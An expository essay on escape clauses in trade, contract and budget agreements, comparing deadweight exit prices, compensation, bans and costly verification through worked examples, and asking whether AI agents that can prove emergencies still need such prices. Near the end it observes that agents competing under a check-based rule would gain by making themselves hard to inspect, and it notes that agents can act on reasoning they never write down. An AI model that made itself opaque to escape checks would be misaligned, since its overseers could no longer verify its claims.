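# Whether AI agents that can prove their emergencies need a price on leaving an agreement

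## What an escape clause is and why its use is made costly

An escape clause lets a party to an agreement suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement, either in stated circumstances or when meeting the obligation would be costly. Most trade agreements contain one. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar treaty on trade barriers, lets a member raise its barriers again when one of its industries suffers "serious injury". Many national budget rules allow a larger deficit in an emergency, and US retirement plans waive the penalty on early withdrawals in certain listed circumstances. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) contrasts such agreements with arms control treaties. Some arms treaties let a country withdraw after giving notice, but the ones it examines do not let a country suspend its duties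 for a bad year and then resume them.

A party that uses an escape clause usually has to give something up in return. Under the original GATT rules, a country that invoked Article XIX had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation from them. The usual explanation for requiring this even of a party in real trouble is that nobody else can see the trouble, so a party with none could claim the same relief. AI agents, meaning programs that act for people or firms, may weaken that explanation, because they might be able to prove that an emergency is real by showing their code, the reasoning they wrote out before acting, or their sensor records.

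### Rigid promises and free exits

Suppose a guest books a week at a small guest house. The owner turns other people away, so a late cancellation costs her $300. The guest gains $50 by cancelling if he has merely lost interest, $200 if a friend has offered him a better week elsewhere, and $1,000 if his father is in hospital. Only the guest knows which is true. Economists call such private information a party's type, and here the type is how much the guest gains by suspending his obligation.

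A guest who cannot cancel a booking must keep it even when his father is ill, giving up $1,000 to save the owner $300. But if cancelling is free, a guest who has lost interest will cancel too, gaining $50 and costing the owner $300. Pelc, in *Making and bending international rules*, describes the same dilemma for treaties, whose designers must allow the flexibility that governments need while preventing its abuse. Rosendorff and Milner write that if using an escape clause has no cost, countries "will invoke it all the time".

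The guest house can solve its problem by charging $300 for cancelling, without asking the guest for a reason. He will pay if his father is ill. Otherwise he will keep the booking, because escaping boredom or taking up his friend's offer isn't worth $300 to him. Setting terms so that only parties with real hardship choose to exit is called screening.

If the charge goes to the owner, it is a compensatory transfer, a payment from the party that exits to the party harmed. The guest house can instead make cancelling so tedious, with forms and telephone queues, that the guest would pay $300 to avoid the bother. This is a deadweight price, a loss to the exiting party that nobody receives as payment. Economists also call it "money burning". Both charges keep the same guests from cancelling, but the combined gains and losses of guest and owner differ. The table adds these up, compared with a booking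 that the guest keeps.

| Terms of the booking | Lost interest | Better offer | Father in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free exit | −$250 | −$100 | +$700 |
| Exit for $300 paid to the owner | 0 | 0 | +$700 |
| Exit for $300 of wasted effort | 0 | 0 | +$400 |
| Free exit on perfect, costless proof of hardship | 0 | 0 | +$700 |

The figures are invented, but they show how fragile the case for a deadweight price is. If the three kinds of guest are equally common, requiring wasted effort does only slightly better than a free exit, at $133 per guest against $117. If two guests in five have a father in hospital and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds, the free exit does better, at $175 against $160. A deadweight price is worthwhile only where false claims would be frequent and harmful enough to outweigh what honest claimants lose.

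Parties may settle for wasted effort because they often cannot pay each other, even though a payment to the owner does at least as well in every column. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study cases in which institutional or ethical reasons rule out payments, such as a division manager asking headquarters for a larger budget. In Rosendorff and Milner's model of trade agreements, the cost of escape is also deadweight, meaning that nobody receives it, although GATT compensation was a transfer. Some real costs of escape are deadweight too. An industry that seeks protection from imports must spend heavily on lawyers and on evidence of injury, so the procedure for proving hardship works partly as a price.

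Travellers can buy insurance that requires a valid reason for cancelling or pay more for cover that doesn't. According to *Travel Insurance* (2023), a guide from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, ordinary cancellation cover repays a traveller's non-refundable costs if something prevents the trip, subject to exclusions. "Cancel for any reason" cover repays only 50–75% of the trip's price and adds close to 50% to the cost of the insurance, but NAIC notes elsewhere that the reason for cancelling is not relevant. A traveller who cancels a $2,000 trip under this cover therefore loses $500 to $1,000, besides the extra premium. The companies that sold the trip keep that $500 to $1,000, so it is not a deadweight loss, but losing it still discourages travellers with little need to cancel. Those who buy this cover accept these costs so that they don't have to prove why they cancelled.

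Researchers have begun to write contracts for AI agents, and some of these allow no exit. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had language models negotiate over coloured chips that two players need to cross a board. Two players who both finish by the shortest route earn 140 points between them. Under one form of contract, a player promises to supply a chip when its partner steps on a given square. If the player has no such chip left by then, its score immediately drops to zero, regardless of why it ran out.

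Other contracts release the parties when a specified event occurs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that an action respects the contract before taking it. In the paper's sample contract, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa, and places €300 in escrow. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the contract ends and the family gets the €300 back. This is not quite an escape clause, because it ends the agreement rather than suspending a duty under it. But it shows the alternative to a price, which is for the parties to name an event in advance and accept a record of that event as sufficient for release.

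### What a party would have to prove

A party that asks for relief because of hardship claims that an event happened, that the event makes keeping the agreement burdensome, and that the party did not cause the event. Proving one of these claims does not prove the others. A hospital letter may establish that a guest's father is ill, but a guest who has not spoken to his father in twenty years may gain little by cancelling. Similarly, proof that a traveller missed a flight does not show that he missed it by accident.

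Drafters of legal texts usually ask for all three. Article 79 of the United Nations convention on the international sale of goods, reproduced in CISG-online's *Art. 79 CISG*, excuses a party that proves its failure was due to an impediment beyond its control. Halac and Yared report that since 2010 Germany's budget rule has allowed a deviation for natural disasters or unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and have a major impact on its finances. The older version referred only to a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which was far more open to dispute.

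The fullest definition comes from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for commerce. Under *Chapter 6* of its contract principles, hardship exists when events fundamentally alter the balance of a contract, either by raising the cost of a party's obligations or by lowering the value of what it receives. The events must be beyond that party's control. The party must also have been unable to foresee them and must not have accepted the risk, though a court can judge much of that from the contract and the public record. The threshold is high. A carrier that wants 5% more because a political crisis has raised the price of fuel cannot claim hardship. A party whose contract is priced in a slowly weakening currency normally can if a crisis suddenly wipes out some 80% of the currency's value. The party must first ask to renegotiate. If the talks fail within a reasonable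 time, either side can go to court, which may end or adapt the contract. Asking to renegotiate does not in itself entitle the party to stop performing, and UNIDROIT explains this restriction partly by the risk of abuse.

An AI agent's evidence is more relevant to some of these claims than to others. Sensor records are mainly evidence of the event. A delivery drone's log may show high wind, for example, or a server's log a power cut. Even a genuine record does not establish the facts by itself. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a booking field, which may mean either that a hotel issued a confirmation or that the hotel is still holding the room. A contract that depends on such a field must specify which meaning applies, and someone must be responsible for ensuring that the entry matches the fact.

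Code can be evidence of the cost of performance, which is the hardest part for a human party to prove. UNIDROIT accepts a loss of value only if it can be measured objectively, and disregards a change in a party's opinion of what the performance is worth. If a program's code contained its valuation of outcomes, a counterpart could in principle run the valuation with and without the event and compare the results. Today's agents seldom allow this. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, point out that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, where an independently built agent may be unable to read them. The same goes for its valuations. An agent also usually acts for a person or firm, whose losses its code may not record.

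Whether the agent caused the event depends partly on what it did and partly on what it was trying to do. Logs may show its actions, and its written reasoning, the text a language model produces before reaching a decision, could help show its aims. A written plan to run down a battery so that it could skip a delivery would be strong evidence against a claim of bad luck. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence in the agent's favour, since an agent can act on considerations it never writes down.

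### Programs that read one another

Game theorists have studied a more radical kind of openness, in which each party reveals its whole decision rule before anyone acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers two programmers who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by refusing while the other shares. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round of it rational players both refuse. Tennenholtz then considers a game in which each programmer submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Tennenholtz's program shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. If both programmers submit it, both share. If one submits anything else, the other's program refuses, and the programmer who deviated gets at most the payoff of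 mutual refusal. Since neither can gain by switching, the two programs are an equilibrium of this game, which is called a program equilibrium.

The promise in this example holds without a court, a fine or a second round, but it depends on each side seeing the other's actual program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call this a strong assumption because users of a deployed model can often query it without seeing its inner workings. Cooperation is also not the only possible result, since two programs that always refuse are in equilibrium too. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) takes the idea beyond theory with experiments in which language models write the programs themselves.

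The copy-matching program reveals a rule of conduct. The disk-sharing game has no hardship or private information, so there is nothing else to reveal. A programmer could add an escape clause, such as one excusing either side from sharing in a week when its own disk has failed. Two copies would still match and cooperate. But each side could read the clause and not see the other's disk, so neither could check whether a disk failure reported to the other's program was real. DiGiovanni and Clifton address this problem by letting programs disclose such facts conditionally, in what they describe as the first study of program equilibrium under private information.

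### The question of what the price is for

Research on escape clauses developed in political science and the economics of trade, separately from research on programs that read one another, which developed largely in computer science. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite work on war, bargaining and voluntary disclosure, but none on escape clauses. A comparison between the two fields therefore rests partly on inference from results proved for other purposes.

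Halac and Yared observe that if the relevant facts were not private, a fully contingent plan, which sets out in advance what each party should do in every circumstance, would be enough, and no one would need to be kept honest by other means. The last row of the guest-house table shows this case, in which perfect proof recovers everything lost to wasted effort. Whether a price on leaving is still useful when agents can offer proof depends partly on how good the proof is, because a check may confirm the event but not its cost, or may let some false claims through.

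Whether agents that can prove their emergencies still need a price on leaving also depends on what the price does. For Rosendorff and Milner, a country that pays to use an escape clause also signals that it intends to comply in future. A guest who proves that his father is in hospital explains why he cancelled this summer's booking, but gives the owner no particular reason to trust his next one. An agent might also provide that assurance by disclosing its code, if it could show that the disclosed code is the code that governs its behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this among the practical obstacles.

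## Models in which hardship cannot be checked

Rosendorff and Milner showed how a price on exit can sustain an agreement when nobody can check a claim of hardship. In their model, two countries trade a single good and choose their trade barriers anew each period. Each government cares about its consumers, its tariff revenue and the profits of its own firm. The weight it gives to profits represents political pressure and changes at random between periods. A jump in foreign competition or a change in campaign finance rules may raise it. Each government knows its own current pressure but not the other's, and neither knows what pressure it will face later.

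In any single period, the countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each is tempted to raise its barriers. Without an escape clause, they can keep barriers low only by threatening to end cooperation permanently after one breach. That threat must deter a government even in its worst period, when its firms press hardest for higher barriers, so it fails unless governments care a great deal about the future.

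An escape clause adds a third choice, to raise barriers for one period at a cost, k. A government pays k if it would gain more than that by raising its barriers, and otherwise keeps them low. Cooperation resumes in the period after the clause is used. At some cost K, a government is indifferent between paying to stay in the agreement and leaving for ever. If k is below K, the agreement never breaks down, though if k is very low, countries use the clause constantly and get little from the agreement. If k is above K, the first severe shock ends the agreement.

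The countries negotiate k before trade begins. Since they are identical and do not know what pressures they will face, they agree on the cost that makes the agreement most valuable to each of them, up to a maximum of K. Rosendorff and Milner expect a country that absorbs shocks well to want a higher k than one whose government gives in easily to special interests, but they do not model unequal countries.

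Nobody in this model checks whether a government was really under pressure. The international institution checks only that a country using the clause has paid, and informs the other countries.

### A worked example

Suppose that A has an obligation to B in every period. With probability 0.05, A has an emergency and would gain 10 by suspending the obligation. Otherwise it would gain 2. B loses 4 from a suspension in either case, and only A knows whether there is an emergency. The joint gain is A's gain minus B's loss and any deadweight price that A pays. The table compares this joint gain with the outcome if A never suspends, assuming that A keeps its promise when indifferent.

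| Terms | When A suspends | Joint gain per period |
|---|---|---|
| No exit | Never | 0 |
| Free exit | Always | −1.6 |
| Deadweight price of 1 | Always | −2.6 |
| Deadweight price of 2 | In emergencies | 0.2 |
| Deadweight price of 4 | In emergencies | 0.1 |
| Deadweight price of 8 | In emergencies | −0.1 |
| Free exit on perfect, costless proof | In emergencies | 0.3 |

A price that is slightly too low is worse than no price, because A pays it and suspends anyway. A price of 2 is just enough to deter A from suspending in ordinary times. At that price, the pair's joint gain is 4 in each emergency, or 0.2 per period on average. Perfect proof would raise the average to 0.3, so being able to prove an emergency is worth 2 to the pair each time one occurs.

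A price of 2 does better than a ban on exit only because an emergency is worth more to A than 6, the sum of the harm to B and the price. If emergencies were worth 5, the pair would do better with the ban. The price does better than free exit only if emergencies occur in fewer than half of all periods.

The table assumes that A would keep a promise never to suspend, but A may break it if only the value of future cooperation enforces it. Suppose that A and B make the same promise to each other, have emergencies independently, and value each period at 80% of the one before. If the agreement collapsed, both would always suspend, and each would be worse off by 1.6 per period than if both always complied. All future periods together then count four times as much as the present one, so each party would lose 6.4 from a collapse. That loss is too small to deter a party that can gain 10 by suspending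 now, so a promise with no exit lasts only until the first emergency.

With a deadweight price of 2, the agreement is worth 0.2 more per period to each party, so each loses 7.2 if it collapses. A party in an emergency can suspend whether or not it pays, and refusing to pay saves it only 2, so it pays and stays. As the price rises, refusing saves more and the agreement becomes less valuable, until at about 6.3 a party in an emergency would rather leave. This threshold is Rosendorff and Milner's K. Where nobody can enforce a rigid promise, a priced exit should be compared with collapse, which makes the case for it much stronger. But perfect proof would also prevent the collapse, because a party with a proven emergency could suspend for free and would have no reason to leave.

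### When a deadweight price does better than both extremes

Hardship usually comes in degrees. Let x be A's gain from suspending, F(x) the probability that the gain is no more than x, and f(x) its density, which measures how common gains close to x are. If the harm to B is h and the deadweight price is p, A suspends whenever x exceeds p. The average joint gain is then

W(p) = ∫ₚ^∞ (x − h − p) f(x) dx.

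Raising the price slightly has two effects. A party that gains only just p stops suspending. Its gain was no more than the price it paid, so all that its exit left behind was the harm, and the pair now saves h. Meanwhile, everyone who still suspends wastes slightly more. The derivative of W sets the saving against the waste:

W′(p) = h f(p) − (1 − F(p)).

The two effects balance at the price where f/(1 − F), which statisticians call the hazard rate, equals 1/h. Here the hazard rate is the number of parties on the verge of staying relative to the number who would still pay to leave. The balancing price is the best one rather than the worst only if the saving is larger than the waste just below it and smaller just above it, which requires a falling hazard rate. If the hazard rate rises throughout, W falls at first and then rises, so the best terms are either free exit or no exit.

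If A's gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and h is 0.5, the distribution has a rising hazard rate and W(p) = −p(1 − p)/2. Free exit and no exit both give 0, while a price of 0.5 gives −0.125, the worst result of any price. At that price, A suspends only when its gain exceeds the harm, so the claims are sorted perfectly and the exits produce a joint gain of 0.125 before the price is counted. But A pays 0.5 in half of all periods, which wastes 0.25 per period on average. A compensatory transfer of the same size would sort the claims equally well without this waste.

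A deadweight price is more useful when emergencies are rare and extreme. Suppose that A's gain from exit is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x², so that it exceeds 2 in a quarter of periods. The hazard rate is then 2/x, which falls as x rises. If exit harms the other party by 3, free exit gives a joint gain of −1, and the best price is 6, twice the harm. At that price, A exits in about 3% of periods and the joint gain is 0.083, compared with 0.333 under perfect proof. Even in this favorable case, the price achieves only a quarter of what proof could. It deters A from exiting when A's gain is between 3 and 6, although exit would leave the pair better off, and 6 is lost whenever A does exit.

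Whoever sets the price must therefore know how gains are distributed, especially the size of the largest ones, and not just the average. The example with emergencies worth 10 meets the condition because A's gain is nearly always 2, occasionally far higher, and never between 2 and 10.

This condition conflicts with Rosendorff and Milner's appendix, which gives a formula for the cost of escape that the countries will negotiate. The appendix states that the formula gives a maximum if the hazard rate is rising and a country gains more, on average, from raising barriers when the other has raised its own. Let G(k) be the probability that a country keeps its barriers low when the cost of escape is k. Under those conditions, the appendix's test for a maximum requires at least that G″ be below −2(G′)²/(1 − G). But with a rising hazard rate, G″ cannot be below −(G′)²/(1 − G), so the formula gives a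 local minimum.

The formula also uses the average payoff from escape across all levels of political pressure, although only governments under high pressure pay to escape, so it leaves out the benefit of screening. The argument that too high a cost leads to collapse does not depend on the formula, but the claim that a moderate cost is best needs a condition closer to the one derived above.

### Other results on wasteful penalties

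The same ratio matters in a problem from computer science. Hartline and Roughgarden's *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* asks how to share out something scarce, such as access to a network, when users cannot pay money. The system can still make users waste time or effort by delaying their traffic or demanding a pointless computation. Suppose two users want one place, worth 10 to one of them and 2 to the other. In an auction where users bid wasted effort, the user who values the place more wins and wastes 2, the most the other would have bid, so 8 remains. A lottery wastes nothing and yields 6 on average. If the place were worth 10 and 8, the auction would leave only 2 and the lottery would yield 9. The lottery is better whenever the higher value is less than three times the lower.

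More generally, the auction is the best rule when the hazard rate is falling, and the lottery is best when it is rising. Hartline and Roughgarden prove this by showing that what users keep, after their wasted payments, equals the average of (1 − F)/f over those who get a place. The same calculation applies to an escape clause, with h subtracted for each exit. It also covers menus of terms, such as a low price for a small chance of release alongside a high price for certain release. If the hazard rate is rising, either free exit or no exit does at least as well as any such menu.

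Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal private good allocation*, studied participants who can also pay one another. They found that if the hazard rate is rising, the best deterministic rule never takes a net payment out of the group.

Delay and computation would be easy to impose on AI agents, but Hartline and Roughgarden assume that everyone knows how burdensome a given delay is for each user. An agent with cheap hardware would find a computational penalty trivial, while one with a tight deadline might find a short delay ruinous. An agent's willingness to accept such a penalty would then reflect its circumstances as much as its hardship. Where the assumption holds, the loss compared with a system that uses real money grows at most with the logarithm of the number of users, which Hartline and Roughgarden consider relatively modest.

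These examples treat exit as all or nothing. Many obligations can be partly met, and the parties can then limit how far anyone may depart from them. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied a person who plans to save but expects to be tempted to overspend. She will later learn how urgent her spending needs are, but nobody else can verify that urgency. She must therefore decide in advance which combinations of spending and saving to allow herself. She could allow high spending only if she also throws some money away, which would be a deadweight price.

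If the distribution of a person's needs meets a certain condition, the best rule is a minimum level of savings. She may spend up to a limit for any reason, but may never exceed it. A supply contract could similarly let the supplier deliver as little as 80% of an order without explanation, but never less.

The condition limits how quickly higher levels of need become rarer. Let β be the weight the tempted person gives to the future, as a fraction of the weight she thinks right when planning. For each 1% increase in need, the density may fall by at most about (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent, which is 4.3% if β is 0.7. Most common distributions meet the condition when temptation is mild. If the density falls faster, some other rule does better than a minimum level of savings. That rule may involve waste, or it may only forbid a middle range of spending, so that she must choose between spending a little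 and spending a lot.

This agrees with the hazard-rate result that waste can be worthwhile only if the number of parties falls quickly as need grows. But a savings floor lets a person with the gravest need spend no more than a person with serious need. Amador and colleagues accept this because temptation would lead people with near-maximum need to spend more than even the greatest possible need could justify. That argument assumes an upper limit on need, which emergencies may not have.

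In a 2013 comment, Ambrus and Egorov showed that waste can be part of the best rule even when there are only two levels of need, correcting Amador and colleagues' conclusion that it is never required in that case. Amador and colleagues had also concluded that waste can be required with three levels. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives sufficient conditions for wasteful spending to be part of the best contract and applies them to a model of cooperation. For trade agreements, *The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps* gives conditions under which governments with private information do best with a simple ceiling on tariffs.

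### Paying with future flexibility

Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, start from such ceilings. In their model, as in Rosendorff and Milner's, political pressure varies at random and each government sees only its own. They first consider an escape clause that allows any government claiming exceptional pressure a second, higher ceiling. If governments give up nothing to use the clause, it is worthless, because the lower ceiling constrains nobody.

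They then look for costs that would make the clause useful. Compensation works, and it can produce the ideal tariffs if governments are patient enough. Another option is to require a government that uses the clause to apply one fixed, high tariff, rather than letting it choose any tariff up to a ceiling. A government under mild pressure would not use the clause, because the fixed tariff would be higher than it wants. But the tariff may also be higher than a government under real pressure wants, in which case it hurts both that government and its trading partner.

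The third possibility comes from the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards. After a country protects an industry under this agreement's escape clause, it must wait as long as the protection lasted before it can do so again. Bagwell and Staiger model this as a ban on using the clause in two consecutive periods. A government that uses the clause in one period cannot use it in the next, when the pressure might be greater, so it saves the clause for when the pressure is strong. This arrangement does better than the best single ceiling if governments are patient, the possible levels of pressure are equally likely, and the higher ceiling is only slightly above the normal one.

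This result holds even though gains are equally likely to take any value, the case in which a deadweight price failed above. The difference is that B receives what A promised while A may not suspend, which offsets part of the loss from A's reduced flexibility.

In the earlier example, gains range between 0 and 1 and the harm is 0.5. If A values the future almost as much as the present, a one-period ban leads it to suspend only when it gains more than about 0.27. It then suspends in about 42% of periods, and the joint gain is 0.057 per period, compared with 0 under either free exit or no exit and −0.125 under a deadweight price of 0.5.

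However, the ban must be long enough to deter A from suspending without an emergency. In the example where emergencies are worth 10 and occur with probability 0.05, a one-period ban is too short. A suspends every second period, and the joint gain is −0.8. A five-period ban is just long enough to make A suspend only in emergencies. The joint gain is then 0.24 per period, higher than the 0.2 from a deadweight price, although A is barred from suspending a fifth of the time, even if an emergency occurs.

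Such a ban requires no money and no proof of hardship, only a record of who used the clause and when. But it deters only parties that expect to need the clause again. An AI agent set up for a single task would lose nothing by being barred afterwards, unless the ban also applied to the person or firm it acts for. Bagwell and Staiger also assume that the pressure in one period is independent of the pressure in the next. If emergencies tend to last, as droughts and recessions do, a party in real trouble gives up more by using the clause than one merely taking advantage of it, so the ban may deter the party in trouble instead of the opportunist.

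In these models, the private information can be just the severity of a hardship. Bagwell and Staiger accept that trading partners can often see that a government is under pressure, but their argument requires only that the partners cannot verify how much pressure. An agent that could prove that an emergency had happened, but not how severe it was, would leave its counterpart in a similar position. Bagwell and Staiger also suggest that the World Trade Organization, with stronger courts and powers of investigation than GATT had, may have been trying to rely more on establishing the facts and less on charging for escape from commitments. They leave open whether that is practical.

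## Models in which hardship can be checked at a cost

An ordinary loan contains a kind of escape clause. The borrower owes a fixed sum, but it can owe less if it opens its books and shows that its income is too low to pay. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, explained why contracts might take this form when only the borrower knows its income and verifying it costs money. Without a check, the payment cannot depend on the income the borrower reports, because the borrower would report whichever income led to the smallest payment. All unchecked borrowers must therefore pay the same amount. A borrower with a low income asks for a check because it will then owe less, so the parties spend money on verification only when income is low.

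### Checking claims in the worked example

In the earlier example, A has an emergency in 5% of periods. A gains 10 by suspending its obligation in an emergency and 2 by doing so in ordinary times, while B loses 4 either way. Suppose a check costs 0.5 and reveals without error whether there is an emergency. If B checks every claim and refuses the false ones, A has no reason to lie, so the pair pays for a check only in emergencies.

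| Terms | Waste per emergency | Joint gain per period |
|---|---|---|
| Deadweight price of 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Check on every claim | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Check on one claim in five, with a penalty of 8 for a lie | 0.1 | 0.295 |
| Perfect, costless proof | 0 | 0.3 |

Checking every claim does better than a price on leaving whenever a check costs less than 2, A's gain from lying, because the price has to match that gain. If A gained 3 by lying in ordinary times, the price would have to rise to 3, but a check would still cost 0.5.

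If a liar who is caught loses more than the relief it asked for, B can save money by checking only some claims, chosen at random. With a penalty of 8 and a check on one claim in five, a liar gains 2 four times out of five and loses 8 one time in five, so on average it gains nothing. Nobody lies, so nobody pays the penalty. Townsend also found that random checks can leave both parties better off than fixed ones.

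The saving depends on the penalty. If the penalty beyond refusal is P, B must check a share 2/(2 + P) of claims, which is all of them when P is zero and almost none when P is huge. Halac and Yared point out that a model of random checks must limit the penalty, because otherwise a rule-maker could always do better by checking less and punishing more. How large a penalty an AI agent could suffer is a separate problem, which also matters when checks are sometimes wrong.

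Random checks also require B to keep its word. Since A is honest, B's checks never catch a false claim, and B would rather save the 0.5. If B decides whether to check each claim as it arrives, A lies often enough that one claim in eight is false, which makes a check just worth the 0.5 to B. The joint gain is then about 0.27 if nobody receives the penalty, slightly less than if B had bound itself to check every claim. Halac and Yared add that outsiders can easily see whether a rule-maker carries out every check it promised, but not whether it ran a lottery fairly. Two programs could reduce that difficulty by using a random number that neither controls to decide which claims to check.

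Sometimes staff or time limits the number of checks more than money does. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies someone who divides a resource among several claimants but can audit only some of them. The best rule audits selected claimants at random and also adjusts the amounts it grants, so not everyone receives the ideal amount even when audits are error-free.

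### Free choice up to a limit, and proof above it

Checks can also supplement a limit on partial departures, such as the savings floor in Amador and colleagues' model. Halac and Yared (2020) study this combination in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*. In their model, a company's headquarters sets a spending rule for a division that knows its own needs but always wants to spend more than it needs. Headquarters cannot use payments to influence the division, but it can pay for an audit that reveals the division's needs exactly.

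If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The division may spend any amount up to the limit without giving a reason. To spend more, it must request an audit. Headquarters then grants exactly what the division needs if that is far enough above the limit, and otherwise punishes the division for requesting the audit.

This example of the rule uses the same proportions as Halac and Yared's own illustration. Suppose a division needs between 50 and 150, with every amount equally likely, and always wants 12 more than it needs. Headquarters loses half the square of the gap between what the division spends and what it needs. Without audits, the best rule is a spending limit of 138, and headquarters loses 60.5 on average.

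If an audit costs 2, headquarters should let divisions spend up to 52 without one and audit every division that needs more than 54. Its average loss, including the cost of audits, falls to 1.95, compared with 2 if it audited every division. Halac and Yared prove that auditing everyone is never best, however cheap an audit is. Headquarters can always let a division skip the audit if it accepts the smallest amount that any division needs. Only a division that needs barely more than this will accept, and leaving it slightly short of money costs headquarters less than an audit would.

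If audits are more expensive, at 80 each, auditing the neediest divisions costs more than it saves. Headquarters can still improve on a plain limit by auditing only divisions that need between 102 and 126. Without an audit, a division may spend either up to 90 or exactly 138. A division that needs 85 would like to spend 97, but it settles for 90 because 138 is far more than it wants. The gap between 90 and 138 therefore restrains divisions with moderate needs, and headquarters avoids the cost of auditing the neediest. The average loss is 53.8, against 60.5 with a plain limit.

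To make this work, headquarters must sometimes act against its own interest. A division that needs 120 could avoid an audit by spending 138, so headquarters must grant it 126 even though the audit shows that 120 is enough. Headquarters must also punish a division that needs 100 and asks for an audit, although both sides would prefer to raise that division's budget from 90 to 100.

Halac and Yared doubt that real organisations can always keep such promises. They consider a headquarters that must honour requests for audits but can revise the division's budget after seeing the result. Under a mild further condition, this headquarters cannot audit middling claims while leaving higher ones unaudited. A limit with an escape clause is then the best rule whenever audits are worthwhile.

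This weakness is also a reason to charge for claims, even when proof is perfect. A headquarters that can keep its promises should make audits free for the division. But if it always grants whatever an audit shows is necessary, every division that needs more than the limit allowed without an audit will ask for one. The divisions that don't ask have smaller needs, so headquarters lowers the limit to suit them, and more divisions then ask for audits. In the numerical example, this continues until headquarters audits nearly everyone. Halac and Yared note that headquarters may therefore want an audit to cost the division something. This reason applies only because audits also cost headquarters money.

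Halac and Yared discuss imperfect audits without fully modelling them. An audit that is sometimes inconclusive but never wrong can still deter lies if penalties can be severe enough. The rule must then state what a division gets after an inconclusive audit. False results are a bigger problem, because deterring liars then means punishing some honest claimants. Halac and Yared expect their results to hold roughly if audits are accurate enough. An audit that reveals almost nothing is equivalent to a deadweight price, because it burdens claimants without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

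### When the claimant pays for the proof

In trade agreements, the government that wants relief has to pay for an investigation. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models an agreement in which a government may set any tariff up to a cap. To go higher, it must pay a cost, c, to prove how much political pressure it faces. It may then set the tariff that is best for both countries together at that level of pressure.

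The cost of proof deters minor claims, as a price would, but Beshkar and Bond find that it deters too few of them, because the government ignores the harm to foreign exporters. The agreement should therefore reject some claims that governments would pay to prove. They compare this to the World Trade Organization's requirement that injury to an industry be serious. In the simpler setting where A either suspends its obligation or does not, A will pay for proof if its gain exceeds c, but the pair benefits only if that gain exceeds c plus the harm to B.

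The example with rare, extreme emergencies shows how much such a threshold matters. A's gain exceeds x with probability 1/x², exit harms B by 3, and the best deadweight price is 6, which gives a joint gain of 0.083. If proof also costs 6 and the agreement releases A for any proven gain, the joint gain is again 0.083. If the agreement releases A only for a proven gain above 9, the joint gain rises to 0.111. With the best threshold, proof gives a higher joint gain than the best price as long as proof costs less than 9. The parties can raise the threshold without making each remaining exit more wasteful, whereas raising the price does make it more wasteful.

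Low-cost proof can be worse than no proof if the agreement sets no threshold for how severe a hardship must be. If proof cost 1 and the agreement released A for any proven hardship, A would leave in every period and the joint gain would be −2, compared with −1 under free exit. With a threshold of 4, the joint gain would be 0.25. An agreement cannot apply a threshold to an AI agent that can prove an event but not its severity, so it might still need a price on leaving to deter minor claims.

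Beshkar and Bond also find that lowering the cost of proof never raises the best tariff cap and may reduce it. Governments can then rely more on escape and less on the freedom to vary tariffs below the cap. Under some conditions, such as when all levels of pressure are equally likely, the best agreement offers only one of these two kinds of flexibility.

The model also predicts that countries with more influence over world prices should have lower caps and use escape more often, because their tariffs do more harm abroad. Data from World Trade Organization members fit this pattern. The estimated likelihood of using the escape clause is at most 0.2% in sectors at the 5th percentile of market power and between 0.7% and 1% in sectors at the 95th. This is only indirect evidence about the cost of proof. Beshkar and Bond also cite a 2008 study by Kucik and Reinhardt that found lower caps in countries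 with antidumping laws. That finding supports the model if, as Beshkar and Bond assume, such laws make proof cheaper.

### Whether to use checks and wasted effort together

The arguments for combining checks with wasted effort come mainly from research on allocating scarce goods. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a funder with one grant and several applicants. Each applicant knows how valuable the grant would be if it received it, and the funder can find this out at a cost. Apart from the grant, no money passes between them, and the worst penalty for lying is to receive nothing.

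The best rule names a favoured applicant in advance. If nobody else claims a value above a certain threshold, the favoured applicant gets the grant without a check. Otherwise, the funder checks the applicant whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost of checking it, and awards the grant if the claim is true. The funder makes at most one check, however many people apply. Exaggeration does not help, because an applicant who would win by making a high claim always faces a check.

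Other things being equal, the favoured applicant should be the one who costs the most to check. In the model, nobody can influence that cost. If AI agents competing for relief under such a rule could choose how open to be, they would gain by making themselves hard to inspect.

Patel and Urgun (2024), in *Costly Verification and Money Burning*, add wasted effort, such as tedious application forms, to a similar problem. They find that the best rule takes one of two forms. In one, the funder uses only checks and treats all applicants below some value alike. In the other, the highest claim always wins, and the funder uses both checks and wasted effort. Claims below the cost of a check require only wasted effort, which increases with the claim. Higher claims all require the same wasted effort, but the probability of a check rises with the claim.

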